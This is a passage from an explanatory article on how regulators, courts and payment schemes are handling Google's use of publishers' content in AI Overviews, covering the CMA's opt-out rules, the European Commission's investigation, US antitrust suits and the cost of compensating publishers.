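Google made its own fairness argument about the Gemini app and its other AI products outside Search. If publishers could control grounding and training separately, it said, they might allow grounding, which brings them visitors, but refuse training, which makes the products possible. The CMA kept both under one control for those products, but because it lacked evidence that separating them was necessary, not because of Google's argument.

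None of these rules governs where the answer appears on the page. Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and give readers a way to reach their pages, but it still controls the design. Because websites lost clicks to answers placed at the top, better credits may bring back few visitors. Agarwal and Sen suggest much more prominent links and other designs that preserve a route to the original page.

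### The European investigation and the American lawsuits

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reports that officials were concerned that publishers had no way to block this use. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train its models.

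Google's switch addresses part of the Commission's complaint, but the Commission is also looking at whether publishers received appropriate compensation. A finding against Google on that point could do more than the British rules have done so far, because the Commission can impose fines and order a company to change its conduct. The Commission has no deadline for finishing its investigation.

In the United States, publishers are relying on private lawsuits. Chegg, which sells homework help, sued Google in February 2025, and Penske sued in the federal court in Washington that September. Both argue that Google uses its monopoly in search to make websites supply content for AI answers that compete with those sites. Google calls the claims meritless.

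Because these are competition cases, the plaintiffs have to show that Google tied permission to list their pages in search to permission to use them in AI answers, and that this harmed competition. They do not have to show that AI Overviews copy particular sentences. A win could bring damages and perhaps an order to keep the two permissions separate. Google can now cite its opt-out switch in response to such a request, but the switch does not help it defend the two years in which publishers had no such choice.

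Publishers can also turn to copyright law, where the field experiment may matter. When American courts decide whether a use is fair, they consider whether it replaces the original in the market. Agarwal and Sen say their results bear on this question but cannot settle whether any particular answer broke the law.

### Paying publishers

Google has also begun a pilot scheme that pays publishers for content that appears in AI Overviews, according to MediaPost's *Google Experimental Pilot Pays Publishers For AI Overviews Content* (1 October 2026). According to The Keyword, Microsoft has a paid licensing programme for publishers whose work contributes to answers from its chatbot, Copilot.

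Unlike an opt-out, payment gives publishers a reason to stay and makes each answer cost Google more. In the experiment, each AI Overview prevented about 0.23 clicks. If a visit is worth 2p to a publisher, full compensation would be about 0.46p per answer, or roughly 0.6 cents. If an average search earns Google five cents, that is about 12% of the revenue from the search.

In the earlier model of Google's profit, which uses invented inputs, Google needed 5.7% more searches to break even on AI answers. If it also had to pay publishers 12% of an average search's revenue for each answer, it would need about 17% more. Google could avoid much of that cost by showing fewer answers, especially on searches where few people would have clicked on an advert. Full compensation would therefore pay publishers for the answers and reduce how many Google shows, while a token payment to a few publishers would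 do neither.

Google has little reason to offer full compensation voluntarily, since the sites are worth less to it individually than collectively. The CMA could change that. It has said it will watch whether publishers manage to negotiate deals and may bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value". Impress and the Independent Media Association had already complained that the regulator was putting off the question of payment terms for another 12 months.

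Agarwal and Sen point out that a visit can turn a reader into a subscriber and teach a publisher what its audience wants, and even a good fee per citation replaces neither. Publishers that rely on licence fees would also depend on Google even more than they did when they relied on its clicks. Large publishers may be able to negotiate a deal, but a small gardening site has less bargaining power, since Google can find advice about lawn weeds on thousands of other pages.
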